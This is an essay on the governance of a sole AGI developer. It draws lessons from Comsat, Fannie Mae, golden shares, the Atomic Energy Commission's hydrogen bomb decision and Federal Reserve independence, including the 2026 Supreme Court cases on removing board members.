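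On the other side, presidential appointment and Senate approval would have been rather pointless if the three had the same job as the other directors. The act also gave Comsat public aims, including service to poorer countries and prices that passed on the benefits of the new technology. One compromise was that all 15 directors owed their duty to the company, whose purposes included those aims. This is probably the best reading of the act, but it leaves unclear what a director should do when the aims would cost stockholders money. Congress could have settled the matter in a sentence, much as OpenAI's charter now requires directors to ignore stockholders' financial interests on safety and security.

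Clearer duties might not have made the three much more effective. President Johnson's first appointees were the chairman of General Motors, the head of the country's largest union federation and the president of the University of California. The act gave them no staff of their own, and all three already had demanding jobs.

Shapiro now faces the same question about loyalty. He works for the Commerce Department, but under Delaware's usual rules a director of US Steel owes his duty to the company and its stockholders, which in practice means Nippon Steel. The agreement may deal with this conflict, but outsiders can't check because it is confidential.

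A government that wants to control a board can appoint most of its members, but then the company may legally become part of the government. In *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), the Supreme Court held that Amtrak, the passenger railway, had to respect the constitutional right to free speech as a public agency must, because Congress had created it for public purposes and the government kept permanent authority to appoint a majority of its directors. An AGI developer with such a board presumably could not refuse customers because of their political opinions. That would be a useful protection, which people do not have against a private company.

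### Fannie Mae: five directors and an accounting scandal

Fannie Mae buys home loans from lenders so that they can lend again. It had private shareholders but operated under a federal charter that let the US president appoint five of its 18 directors. The five had to include people from home building, mortgage lending and real estate, industries that benefited when Fannie Mae grew. Their terms ran only until the next annual meeting, which left a new director little time to learn a complicated business.

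Fannie Mae's managers manipulated its accounts, according to its regulator's *Report of the Special Examination of Fannie Mae* (2006). In 1998, for instance, they postponed about $200 million of expenses, which raised earnings per share just enough to trigger maximum bonuses. Fannie Mae later lowered its reported past profits by about $6.3 billion. Presidential appointees were on the board during most of the period of alleged manipulation.

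The regulator found that the board had contributed to the problems by failing to keep itself properly informed or to act independently of Franklin Raines, who was both chairman and chief executive. It also found that the directors had failed to find or correct unsound practices, even after a similar scandal broke in 2003 at Freddie Mac, a rival with the same kind of charter. Raines disputed the accusations, and in 2012 a federal judge threw out shareholders' fraud claims against him for lack of evidence that he had meant to deceive anyone. The regulator's criticism of the board does not depend on whether Raines was dishonest.

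The regulator's examiners discovered what the president's five directors had not. The examiners had the legal power to demand documents, full-time staff and, after Freddie Mac, a good reason to look. Fannie Mae's executives took them seriously, and there is no sign that they worried as much about the directors. According to the 2006 report, the company's lobbyists tried to get Congress to ask the housing department's inspector general to investigate the regulator, and to cut the regulator's budget until its head was replaced.

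President George W. Bush stopped appointing directors to Fannie Mae's board in 2004. The last five terms ended that May, four months before the regulator published its first findings on the company's accounts, so the accounting scandal was not the original reason. The administration had already asked Congress to abolish the seats, because it thought shareholders should choose the directors and that presidential appointments encouraged investors to believe the government would pay Fannie Mae's debts. Congress abolished the seats in July 2008.

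The same law let a new regulator put Fannie Mae into conservatorship and take over all the powers of its directors, officers and shareholders. The regulator did so that September, during the housing crash, and replaced the chief executive. A similar law could let a regulator take over a sole AGI developer under set conditions, such as a serious loss of control over a model. This power would be much more effective than a few board seats, but also much more dangerous if the government wanted the technology for itself.

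### Europe's objection, and the reply from national security

The European Court of Justice has struck down many golden shares under EU law protecting the free movement of capital. The court reasoned that people will be less willing to invest in a company if a government can veto its decisions or stop them from buying more of it.

In 2002 the European Court of Justice ruled against France's golden share in the oil company Elf-Aquitaine. The court accepted that France had a legitimate interest in secure oil supplies, but French law did not state the grounds on which the government could refuse consent, so investors could not predict a refusal. On the same day, the court upheld Belgium's golden shares in two gas companies. Belgium's government could object only to certain decisions about energy infrastructure and supply, after the company had made them and within a fixed time. It had to give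 reasons, and the company could challenge the objection in court.

In 2007 the court applied similar reasoning to government-appointed directors. A German law let the federal government and the state of Lower Saxony each appoint two members of Volkswagen's supervisory board, as long as they owned at least one share. The court held that this gave them more influence than their investment would normally give them, and could discourage other investors.

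US Steel's golden share would probably fail the test that Belgium's golden share passed, since the charter sets no criteria or deadline for the president's decision. Jim Secreto, a former Treasury and Commerce official quoted in The Sun Malaysia, called the arrangement "both risky and unprecedented" and warned that it created uncertainty for global investors. The Harvard note argues, however, that national security sometimes justifies continuing control, and that a veto can be less restrictive than a fixed ban because the company can try to persuade the government not to use it. It adds that the prospect of government involvement may deter a buyer whose takeover would pose little risk. European governments accept the security argument in defence, where Britain has a golden share in BAE Systems and France has one in Thales.

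Deterring investment matters less if the company is the only AGI developer, since its funders may be pushing it to move too fast. But unpredictable vetoes would make it hard for a cautious board to plan. Belgium's requirements that the government give reasons and accept court review would help, and would add little burden. Its rule that the government may object only after the company has acted would not work for AI, because nobody can recall a model once others have copied it, whereas a court can unwind the sale of a pipeline. The government would therefore have to give or refuse consent before a release.

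### When the government needs checking

No Western government is publicly known to have taken a golden share, a board seat or an equity stake in a leading AI developer in 2026. In June, Trump said the government might take stakes in companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026). OpenAI reportedly discussed giving the government 5%, but in July PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) reported no such talks with Anthropic. In China, a state-backed investor took 1% of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, and a seat on the subsidiary's board in 2021. ByteDance is now one of China's leading AI developers.

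*OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) raises one objection to the American plans, that the government would be regulating a company it partly owned. The money alone might not influence the government much. At the valuation of October 2025, a 5% stake in OpenAI was worth about $25 billion, so a delayed release that lowered the share price by 1% would cost the government $250 million, a tiny sum in the federal budget. But a president who had presented the stake as the public's share of AI profits would have a political reason to avoid anything that lowered its value.

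The conflict would be worse if the president wanted the developer to go faster than its board thought safe, or to use its AI against political opponents. A golden share like US Steel's gives the president no direct right to order either. But the president could refuse a charter amendment that strengthened the board, or consent only in return for help with something else. Alvin Velazquez, a labour law professor quoted by Portside, thinks the US Steel share would be valuable to the union under a reliably pro-union president, but calls it "a wild card" under one who is not.

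Congress could not easily hold the veto instead. When it transferred Washington's airports to a regional authority, it required a board of nine members of Congress with power to veto the authority's main decisions. In 1991 the Supreme Court ruled that the board's veto violated the separation of powers.

It would be safer to limit the government's veto to decisions such as releasing a model, starting a larger training run or weakening the board, so that it could not block a decision to stop work. US Steel's terms do nearly the reverse, because they are meant to keep the plants running. If an AGI developer copied them, its board would need the president's permission to idle a data centre or cut investment, so it might not be able to pause development on its own.

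## The US Atomic Energy Commission: a civilian board over a technological monopoly

The United States gave a government board, the Atomic Energy Commission, a monopoly over nuclear technology. The commission took over the wartime atomic bomb project at the start of 1947 and owned the country's plutonium, the plants that made it and, at first, the bombs. In 1949, a majority of its members advised against developing the far more powerful hydrogen bomb, and the president overruled them within three months.

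### Five commissioners and the bodies around them

Under the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (U.S. Congress, 1946), the president appointed five commissioners with the Senate's consent and chose one as chairman. After an initial two years, commissioners were to serve staggered five-year terms. The president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. They worked full time and could hold no other job, so they had far more time for the work than most company directors do.

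The commission owned all fissionable material (such as plutonium, which can sustain a nuclear chain reaction) and every plant able to make enough of it for a bomb. Companies and universities ran many of its plants and laboratories under contract. The contractors had to report to the commission, accept frequent inspections and get its approval before subcontracting.

| Body | Who chose its members | Role |
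|---|---|---|
| General manager | The president, with the Senate's consent | Ran the organisation as the commission directed |
| General Advisory Committee | The president, from civilian life | Nine members who advised on scientific and technical matters |
| Military Liaison Committee | The secretaries of war and the navy | Followed all weapons work and could appeal against the commission's decisions |
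| Joint Committee on Atomic Energy | The leaders of the Senate and the House | Eighteen members of Congress whom the commission had to keep "fully and currently informed" |

Unlike a company board, which can dismiss its chief executive, the commissioners could at first only advise the president on whether to remove the general manager. Congress later gave them the power to appoint and dismiss the manager themselves. They could make bombs only with the president's consent, which they had to obtain at least once a year.

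Civilian control was a reaction against the Army, which had run the bomb project during the war. The War Department backed a bill that would have let serving officers hold the top positions and imposed strict secrecy. Many of the project's scientists campaigned against it because they wanted civilian control and international cooperation. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the public generally supported them, as did groups ranging from the League of Women Voters to the Farm Bureau. Senator Brien McMahon sponsored the bill that became law.

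The scientists won civilian commissioners but much less openness than they wanted. The act allowed the death penalty for passing on nuclear secrets with intent to injure the United States. The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* notes that from Eisenhower's presidency onwards the military again had custody of nearly every American nuclear weapon, though only the president could authorise their use.

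### The hydrogen bomb

In September 1949, President Truman announced that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb. Lewis Strauss, a financier and one of the five commissioners, wanted to respond by developing a hydrogen bomb, then called the Super. It would use an atomic bomb to ignite a reaction that might release 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

The fullest account of what followed is *Atomic Shield* (Hewlett and Duncan 1969), the commission's official history of 1947 to 1952. Hewlett and Duncan had access to classified files, but *The President and the Bomb* cautions that commission officials could require changes to the text. Declassified papers support *Atomic Shield*'s account of the advice and the vote.

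Strauss doubted that he could persuade the other commissioners, so he also went around them. On October 5 he had lunch with Sidney Souers, who ran the staff of the National Security Council, and argued for the Super. Souers found that Truman seemed to know nothing about the weapon but was immediately interested and wanted Strauss to bring the question to the White House quickly. Meanwhile the physicists Edward Teller, Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez made the same case to officers and members of Congress. McMahon, who now chaired the Joint Committee, became the Super's most insistent supporter.

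The commission sought advice from its General Advisory Committee, chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of the Los Alamos laboratory. Eight of the nine members met on October 29 and 30. The General Advisory Committee (1949) thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the Super within five years, but nobody present would endorse such an effort. Six members, including Oppenheimer, wanted the United States to renounce the Super unconditionally because it might become "a weapon of genocide". They argued that the existing stock of atomic bombs was enough to retaliate against a Soviet Super. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" and proposed inviting other countries to renounce it too. The absent member, Glenn Seaborg, had written that he would need to hear good arguments before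 he could recommend against the programme.

The commissioners split three to two. In their memorandum of November 9, printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, chairman David Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth advised Truman not to develop the Super "at this time". Strauss and Gordon Dean, a lawyer, wanted to approach the Soviet Union in secret about controlling such weapons, and to develop the Super if that failed and the Defense Department agreed. Smyth, a physicist, pointed out that the president could reverse a decision to wait more easily than one to go ahead at full speed.

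The commission usually consulted the Defense Department and then decided for itself whether to develop a new type of weapon. This time the commissioners thought the consequences were too great for them to decide alone, and they told Truman, "We recognize fully that this decision is one for the President."

The Super's supporters now focused on persuading Truman. McMahon sent him a letter of about 5,000 words, arguing that one huge explosion was morally no different from many smaller ones that did as much damage. He wrote that catastrophe was "all but certain" if the Soviet Union got the weapon first. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, called it "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the Super if the United States did not. Truman referred the matter to Lilienthal, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson.

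The commission's staff tried to get the military to explain what the hydrogen bomb was for. One staff member, Paul Fine, calculated that unless hydrogen bombs were very large, they would destroy hardly more area than the atomic bombs that the same materials and plants could produce. The military had full access to the commission's technical information but told the commission almost nothing about its own estimates. In January the Joint Chiefs wrote a rebuttal of the General Advisory Committee's report. Lilienthal wanted to show it to Oppenheimer, but Truman treated it as confidential advice, so the committee could not answer it.

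On the morning of January 31, 1950, Acheson brought Johnson and Lilienthal a draft decision. It directed the commission to find out whether a Super was feasible and postponed any decision on producing it. Johnson asked Acheson to take out the postponement, and Acheson agreed. The three reached Truman's office at about 12:35 and left before 12:45. Lilienthal began to explain his objections, but Truman interrupted to say that there was now so much public excitement that he had to go ahead.

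John Manley, the advisory committee's secretary, had asked in December whether the country could develop the Super and then avoid building it. By February 10, the commission was already planning to produce more of the Super's materials than its tests would need. Pike admitted that this stretched Truman's order a little.

### What the commission's authority amounted to

The commissioners never tried to refuse, and the 1946 act would have made refusal nearly pointless. If the Military Liaison Committee objected to anything the commission did or failed to do, it could appeal to the secretary of war or the navy, who could take it to the president for a final decision. The president could also order the commission to let the armed forces make nuclear weapons themselves. A commissioner who defied such an order could presumably have lost the job for neglect of duty.

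Truman could wait for terms to end, so he did not need to dismiss anyone. Lilienthal, exhausted after three years in the post, had already offered his resignation. In July 1948 Congress had extended the first commissioners' terms instead of letting the staggered terms begin, in a law listed in Udell (1976), *Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and Amendments*, so all five seats would come up together in the middle of 1950. That July Truman made Dean chairman, and three years later President Eisenhower gave the post to Strauss, so both members of the minority had led the commission within four years of the vote.

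The majority's opposition did allow 83 days of debate between its memorandum and Truman's decision. Lilienthal told Acheson that if the commission had supported the Super in November, nobody would have considered the fundamental questions. He was probably right, but by then Smyth and Pike were no longer willing to tell Congress they still opposed the weapon.

The scientists had more real authority than the commissioners, because nobody could build the Super without them. In its own memorandum, the commission doubted that an all-out programme could succeed unless leading scientists supported the policy. When Lilienthal told the General Advisory Committee of Truman's decision, some members thought they should resign. He urged them not to leave so soon that it would look like a protest. The advisers would also have had to explain their resignations without revealing secrets, whereas OpenAI's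 employees could organise a public revolt in a weekend.

Hewlett and Duncan think the Super's opponents weakened their position by relying on moral arguments, because they exposed themselves to political attack and lost the protection that technical advisers normally enjoy. This is a little hard on the General Advisory Committee, since the commission had asked it about the weapon's military value and whether the country would use it. The criticism fits Lilienthal better. He saw the decision largely as a moral issue and seems to have changed few minds in the administration.

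The majority may also have been wrong about the Super. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb partly powered by fusion in August 1953 and a full hydrogen bomb in November 1955. The six advisers had thought it "by no means certain" that the Soviets would produce one within a decade. But the design under discussion in 1949 would probably never have worked, and American scientists found a practical one only in 1951. A few months of negotiation might have done the United States little harm, though nobody knows whether Stalin would have agreed to anything.

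### The Oppenheimer hearing

The argument over the Super returned in a security case against Oppenheimer, who had left the General Advisory Committee but was still a consultant to the commission. In November 1953, William Borden, who had headed the Joint Committee's staff and drafted McMahon's letter to Truman, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. Eisenhower cut off Oppenheimer's access to secrets, and in December the commission's general manager, Kenneth Nichols, sent Oppenheimer a list of charges.

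Most of the charges concerned Oppenheimer's Communist friends and relatives, and his conflicting accounts of how a friend had approached him during the war about passing information to the Soviets. The last charge was that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949 and continued to oppose it after Truman's decision. Nichols was hardly a neutral accuser on this point. In 1949, when Nichols was an Army general, Lawrence had asked him to help get the Joint Chiefs to request the weapon.

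A three-member panel heard Oppenheimer's case in secret in the spring of 1954. It found him loyal but recommended, by two votes to one, against restoring his security clearance. The dissenting member called the judgment "a black mark on the escutcheon of our country". The commission then voted four to one against him, citing "defects of character" (McMillan, 2018, *The Ruin of J. Robert Oppenheimer*). Smyth cast the only vote in his favour.

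The commission's majority said it had not relied on Oppenheimer's views about the hydrogen bomb. It had other grounds, such as his admission that he had lied to a security officer during the war. But the commission had known most of the facts about his past when it cleared him in 1947, and Strauss took part in that vote. Oppenheimer's consultancy was also due to expire the day after the 1954 vote, so the commission could have ended his access by doing nothing. The trouble Strauss and Nichols went to is hard to explain unless they also wanted to destroy his influence.

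The effect on later advice is hard to measure. Rabi had signed the harsher-sounding statement against the Super and testified for Oppenheimer, yet he chaired the General Advisory Committee until 1956, so the commission did not remove everyone who had disagreed. But any scientist could now see that confidential advice might be used to accuse them four years later. Some probably kept their objections to themselves or stayed out of government work, and the files would show little evidence of this.

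In December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm cancelled the 1954 decision to revoke his security clearance because the commission had broken its own rules and treated him unfairly. A secret AGI project would also have to decide who could see its test results, and whoever controlled that access could silence a critic by withdrawing it. The project's charter could let advisers appeal a loss of access to an outside body and forbid anyone to use their advice as evidence against them.

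### Promoter and regulator

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies own and run reactors under licence. The commission then had to both encourage a nuclear power industry and protect the public from its dangers.

Within two years these duties came into conflict over Fermi 1, an experimental reactor that a group of companies wanted to build between Detroit and Toledo. In June 1956, the commission's safety advisers reported that they lacked enough information to be sure it could operate there without endangering the public. The commission kept the report from the public and issued a construction permit in August. It reasoned that the companies could answer the safety questions during construction and would still need a separate licence to operate.

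Labour unions sued, and in 1961 the Supreme Court accepted the commission's approach. Justice William Douglas dissented, arguing that once a company had spent millions on a reactor, there would be momentum to let it run. In October 1966, a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant in Fermi 1 and some of the fuel melted, but nobody was hurt. The accident shows that the risk the advisers wanted to examine was real, though it does not prove that their particular concerns were right. Douglas's objection applies at least as strongly to AI, because a developer that leaves the main safety review until after a training run will have spent far more than millions.

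By the early 1970s, critics inside and outside Congress doubted that the commission could judge reactors it was supposed to promote. An October 1974 law abolished it and divided its work between a research agency, later part of the Department of Energy, and a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Under *42 USC 5841*, the new regulator's members got the same protection from removal as the old commissioners, in the same words.

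A sole AGI developer's board would have a similar conflict, since it would be responsible both for the project's success and for judging its safety. Sam Altman has suggested a Nuclear Regulatory Commission for AI, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Meet the Bulletin's new editor-in-chief, Sharon Weinberger* (2024). That would be an outside regulator with no duty to promote AI, so it would avoid the conflict that undid the Atomic Energy Commission.

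### A model or a warning for AI

Others prefer the original commission. *What AI nationalization could really look like* recounts a 2023 proposal by Charles Jennings, a former technology executive, that the government nationalise key parts of AI under a "Humane AI Commission" loosely based on the Atomic Energy Commission. An essay quoted by Tanglao (2024), in *to whom does the world belong*, explains the attraction: the government owned the technology but outsourced most of the work, so the commission "controlled the core and had all the leverage", and it was fairly well insulated from daily politics.

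The commission had a great deal of leverage over its contractors. It owned their plants and materials and could inspect their work, which gave it much more power than OpenAI's directors had in 2023. But it had very little leverage over the president, and the hydrogen bomb decision was exposed to politics. The same essay mentions the AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton's fear of nationalisation under leaders such as Donald Trump or Vladimir Putin. A board built like the commission would offer little protection against such leaders.

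Critics usually warn that the commission held back innovation. An opinion article in The Hill calls it "a cautionary tale against nationalization" and recommends light regulation and market-driven experiments. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* also cites the economist Alfred Kahn's argument that a commission responsible for an industry's performance comes to identify the public interest with the existing companies. Fermi 1 gives that argument some support.

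The complaint that the monopoly slowed innovation is plausible for civilian nuclear power, which private companies could not develop independently before 1954, but not for weapons. The American stockpile grew from about 300 warheads in 1950 to more than 18,000 in 1960, so a state monopoly could move extremely fast when the president and Congress wanted it to. Anyone who hopes a single AGI project would be cautious has more reason to worry about that speed than about slow innovation.

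The commission's control also depended on a scarce physical material. A bomb required plutonium or enriched uranium, and the commission owned the country's entire supply. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent in AI, but many companies already own them and use them for ordinary business. And once a model exists, a thief can copy it. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that, without government help, developers may be unable to stop determined states from stealing their models. Government control doesn't guarantee security either. Two days after Truman's decision, the commissioners learned that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos during the war, had been a Soviet spy.

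Another difference is that the commission had a foreign rival. It was the only nuclear developer in the United States, but the strongest argument for building the Super was that the Soviet Union might build one first. A national AGI project would face the same argument if China had its own project, and its board would probably lose that argument in much the same way.

The government could also overrule the commission at any time. This made the board weak, but it meant that an elected president made the final decision and no commissioner could use the bomb to take power. A private AGI developer might one day be too powerful for its government to overrule.

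A charter could keep the elected government in charge and still give the board a veto. The 1946 act required the president's consent to produce weapons, but not the commission's. If it had required both, the three commissioners who opposed the Super could have blocked its production until Congress amended the act. Congress wanted the weapon and would probably have done so quickly, but it would have had to debate the question in public first.

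## Central bank boards: insulation from politics, with public accountability

Members of the Atomic Energy Commission had fixed terms and were protected from dismissal, but the law let Truman make the final decision, and all five terms expired together five months after he made it. Modern central banks protect their boards better on both points. The US Federal Reserve (the Fed) can raise interest rates just before an election, and the president has no legal power to overrule it.

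### Seven seats and fourteen-year terms

The president appoints the Fed's seven governors with the Senate's consent. Each term lasts 14 years, and one ends on January 31 of every even-numbered year, so a president can fill two of the seven seats in four years if nobody leaves early. A board with n seats and staggered terms of T years gives a president about 4n/T appointments in a four-year term. The Atomic Energy Commission's planned five-year terms would have let a president fill four of its five seats.

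A president must appoint four governors to have chosen a majority. If every governor served a full term, the fourth seat would open just over seven years after a president first takes office, near the end of a second term. Presidents often appoint a majority sooner, because few governors stay for the full 14 years. The president also chooses one governor as chair for four years, but the chair has only one vote.

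By law, the president can dismiss a Fed governor only "for cause". The Fed also funds itself, mainly with interest on the bonds it holds, and sets its own budget, so Congress cannot pressure it by threatening its funding.

A committee with 12 votes sets interest rates. The seven governors and the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York have one vote each, and the other 11 regional bank presidents take turns holding the remaining four. Commercial banks own the regional banks, and each regional bank's directors choose its president. A US president who had filled two governors' seats would still need five more votes to cut rates. But the governors must approve every regional president, normally every five years, so a group that held four of the seven governors' seats could eventually influence the regional presidents' five votes too.

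### A promise that politicians would break

The economic argument for insulation comes from Kydland and Prescott (1977) and Barro and Gordon (1983). If prices rise faster than people expected, employment may rise for a while. A simple version of Barro and Gordon's model gives the government's loss as

L = π²/2 − b(π − πᵉ)

where π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation people expected, and b is what the government gains from each point of surprise. Suppose b is 4 and the government promises zero inflation. If people believe the promise, the government does best to break it and choose 4%, which turns a loss of 0 into a gain of 8. But people can work this out, so they expect 4% from the start. The surprise disappears, and the government is left with a loss of 8 that it could have avoided if anyone had believed it. A central bank that gains nothing from surprises can make the promise believable.

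A government can also break the promise by changing the law. Congress could rewrite the Fed's charter with an ordinary statute, whereas all 27 EU members would have to agree to change the treaty that protects the European Central Bank's independence. The treaty forbids the bank's decision-makers to take instructions from any government. It also lets a dismissed national central bank governor appeal to the EU's Court of Justice, where the judge is not appointed by the government in the dispute. The Fed has no such protection. In 2018 Latvia's anti-corruption bureau barred the country's governor, Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, from office over bribery allegations. The court annulled the ban a year later because Latvia had not given it enough evidence.

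Central banks accept public scrutiny in return for their independence. On the day of a decision, the Fed announces how each member voted. It publishes minutes three weeks later and full transcripts after five years, and its chair testifies to Congress twice a year. In 2012, under Ben Bernanke, now a trustee at Anthropic, it adopted an inflation target of 2%. A separate agency calculates the price index, so the Fed does not measure its own results. When inflation reached about 7% in 2022, the public could see that the Fed had missed its target.

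### Does independence lower inflation?

*Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993) compared 16 rich countries from 1955 to 1988. It scored each central bank's independence by averaging two existing indices, with 4 as the highest score.

| Country | Independence score | Average inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 4 | 3.0% |
| Switzerland | 4 | 3.2% |
| United States | 3.5 | 4.1% |
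| United Kingdom | 2 | 6.7% |
| Italy | 1.75 | 7.3% |
| New Zealand | 1 | 7.6% |

Countries with more independent central banks had clearly lower inflation, and Alesina and Summers found no sign that these countries had slower growth or higher unemployment.

But a country where people hate inflation may both create an independent central bank and keep prices stable, so the bank's charter may not be the cause of low inflation. Germans, for example, remembered the hyperinflation of 1923. The economist Adam Posen argued in the 1990s that the real cause was a financial industry that opposed inflation and had the political influence to defend a central bank that fought it. Campillo and Miron (1997) allowed for other differences between countries, such as openness to trade and past inflation, and found that independence explained little of the difference in inflation.

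Legal independence may also differ from independence in practice. Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992) studied up to 72 countries and found that a bank's legal independence was associated with lower inflation in rich countries but not in developing ones, where how often the governor changed was a better guide. Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority applies here too, since a governor can have a five-year term by law in a country where governors last two years.

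Thomas Drechsel looked for direct evidence of political pressure by using archives to count meetings and calls between presidents and Fed officials. He found more than 800 from 1933 to 2016, including 160 for Richard Nixon and six for Bill Clinton. Because many of these conversations were innocent, Drechsel used a well-documented case to identify pressure in the data. Before the 1972 election, Nixon pressed the Fed's chair, Arthur Burns, for easy money. Drechsel estimated that six months of pressure half as strong as Nixon's eventually raises prices by more than 8%, with no clear benefit to the economy. His method separates cause from effect better than comparing countries does, but it depends heavily on one president and on a decade when oil prices were also soaring.

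More recently, Turkish President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, who believes that high interest rates cause inflation, dismissed three central bank governors between July 2019 and March 2021. He fired the third, Naci Ağbal, two days after Ağbal raised the main rate to 19%. Ağbal's successor cut it to 14% by the end of the year. Inflation rose from about 16% in March 2021 to more than 85% in October 2022. Energy prices were rising everywhere, but euro area inflation peaked at under 11%, so energy prices can explain only a small part of Turkey's increase.

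### The attempt to remove Lisa Cook

President Trump has repeatedly demanded lower interest rates. On August 20, 2025, the head of the federal housing finance regulator published a letter accusing Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, of mortgage fraud. According to the letter, she had claimed two homes as her main residence in 2021, before she joined the Fed. Less than half an hour later, Trump posted that she must resign, and on August 25 he announced that he had fired her. No president had tried to fire a governor before in the Fed's 111 years. Cook denies the accusation, and prosecutors have not charged her. She sued, and a judge ordered that she stay in office during the case.

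Trump's administration also pressured the chair, Jerome Powell. Rugaber (2026) reports in *Lawyers for Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook say White House hearing set up* that the Justice Department tried to investigate Powell over brief testimony about a building renovation. A judge threw out the subpoenas, and the department later dropped the case. Kevin Warsh, Trump's choice, became chair in May 2026.

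Chairs usually leave the board when their successor takes over, but Powell kept his seat as a governor, which he can hold until January 2028. Williams (2026), in *Who really controls the Fed board?*, warned of a power struggle unlike any in a generation. When Warsh took over, Trump had appointed three of the seven governors to their current seats, so filling either Cook's seat or Powell's would have given him a majority.

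On June 29, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court decided two cases about the president's power to dismiss board members. One began when Trump fired the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. He alleged no misconduct, though the statute allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Court held by six votes to three that this protection was unconstitutional. The FTC writes binding rules, judges cases and sues companies. The majority reasoned that these are executive powers, which the Constitution gives to the president, and that the president must be able to remove anyone who uses them. The ruling overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 precedent on which dozens of independent agencies had relied.

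The U.S. Supreme Court then made an exception for the Fed in *Trump v. Cook* (2026), by five votes to four. The majority traced the Fed back to the First and Second Banks of the United States, which Congress founded in 1791 and 1816 and kept largely free of presidential control. It rejected the government's argument that almost any concern about a governor's conduct justified dismissal, and Cook's argument that only failings in office counted. "Cause" must meet a "substantial threshold", which depends on how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's work. A governor must also hear the evidence and get a chance to answer it before the president decides, and Cook did not. Courts can review the decision and keep the governor in office while they do so.

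The Court did not decide whether the mortgage allegations would be sufficient cause, and it confirmed in a footnote that Trump could try again. In October he set up a committee to hear the case. ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026) reports that its three members are his chief economic adviser and two other officials he chose. Cook's lawyer called the committee a façade for a decision already made, and in November Cook refused to attend the hearing, which the administration has scheduled for December 14.

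For-cause protection has therefore kept Cook in her seat for more than 15 months after Trump announced her dismissal. Staying has put a considerable burden on her, and another governor might have resigned on the first day. The protection may also fail to stop less visible pressure. The Court observed that governors who knew any past misstep could get them removed would have this in mind when they voted, and nobody could detect that from the published votes.

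Trump faced an obstacle in the Senate as well as in the courts. Democrats won control of the Senate in November 2026, and the new Senate could refuse to confirm his next nominees. Nick Timiraos of the Wall Street Journal, quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Kevin Warsh Inherits a Fed Board He Cannot Reshape* (2026), thinks this may be the strongest check yet on Trump's plans for the Fed.

### What is left for a new federal board

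A federal board for AI could probably not get the Fed's protection against removal without cause. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) describes the Fed as the only exception so far, and suggests that courts may look for precedents from the country's founding before they allow another. AI has no such precedent. According to DLA Piper (2026), the dissenting justices in the FTC case listed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission among the bodies whose heads the president could now dismiss without cause. If they are right, its commissioners are no longer protected by the wording that Congress reused from the old Atomic Energy Commission.

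A board that only ran a government laboratory could argue that it did not enforce laws against private parties. That might work, because the Court left the limits of executive power open, but it would be a difficult argument for a project that also supplied the armed forces. Congress could not easily avoid the problem by giving the job to the Fed, because the ruling in Cook's case does not cover new regulatory powers with little connection to monetary policy. The exception may not be secure, since it survived by only one vote. Talking Points Memo reports that Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked in dissent, "How can history support both a categorical rule and a carveout?"

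The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists some requirements that Congress can still impose: Senate consent to appointments, a quorum, or a supermajority for important decisions. How well these would work for an AI board depends on what happens when the board cannot act. Suppose four members of a five-member board must approve a larger training run before it starts. A president who dismissed two opponents would need the Senate to confirm at least one replacement before the run could begin. If the project could instead continue until four members voted to stop it, the same two dismissals would leave the board unable to stop it. The charter should therefore require the board's approval to proceed and count empty seats as votes against.

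None of this limits a private developer's own charter, as long as the government does not appoint its board.

### Tucker's test, and the goal of benefiting humanity

Even where the law allows an insulated board, a democracy may have good reasons not to create one. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, sets out conditions for such boards in his book *Unelected Power* (2018). According to the economics blog Money and Banking, he thinks governments have delegated too much in some areas and protected officials too little in others, such as financial stability. The table applies his main conditions to interest rates and to an AGI developer whose chartered purpose is to benefit humanity.

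| Condition | Interest rates | AGI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Lawmakers can state a clear goal | Yes, such as 2% inflation | No, since almost any decision could claim to benefit humanity |
| The public broadly agrees on the goal | Mostly | On avoiding catastrophe, but not on how fast to go or who should gain |
| Politicians would be tempted to break their promise | Yes, before elections | Yes, when a valuable model fails a safety test |
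| The tools work, and outside experts can judge their use | Fairly well | A halt would work, but few outsiders could check a sole developer's tests |
| The board makes no major choices about values or the distribution of wealth and power | Mostly | No |
| The legislature can supervise the board | Yes | Only if it sees secret results |

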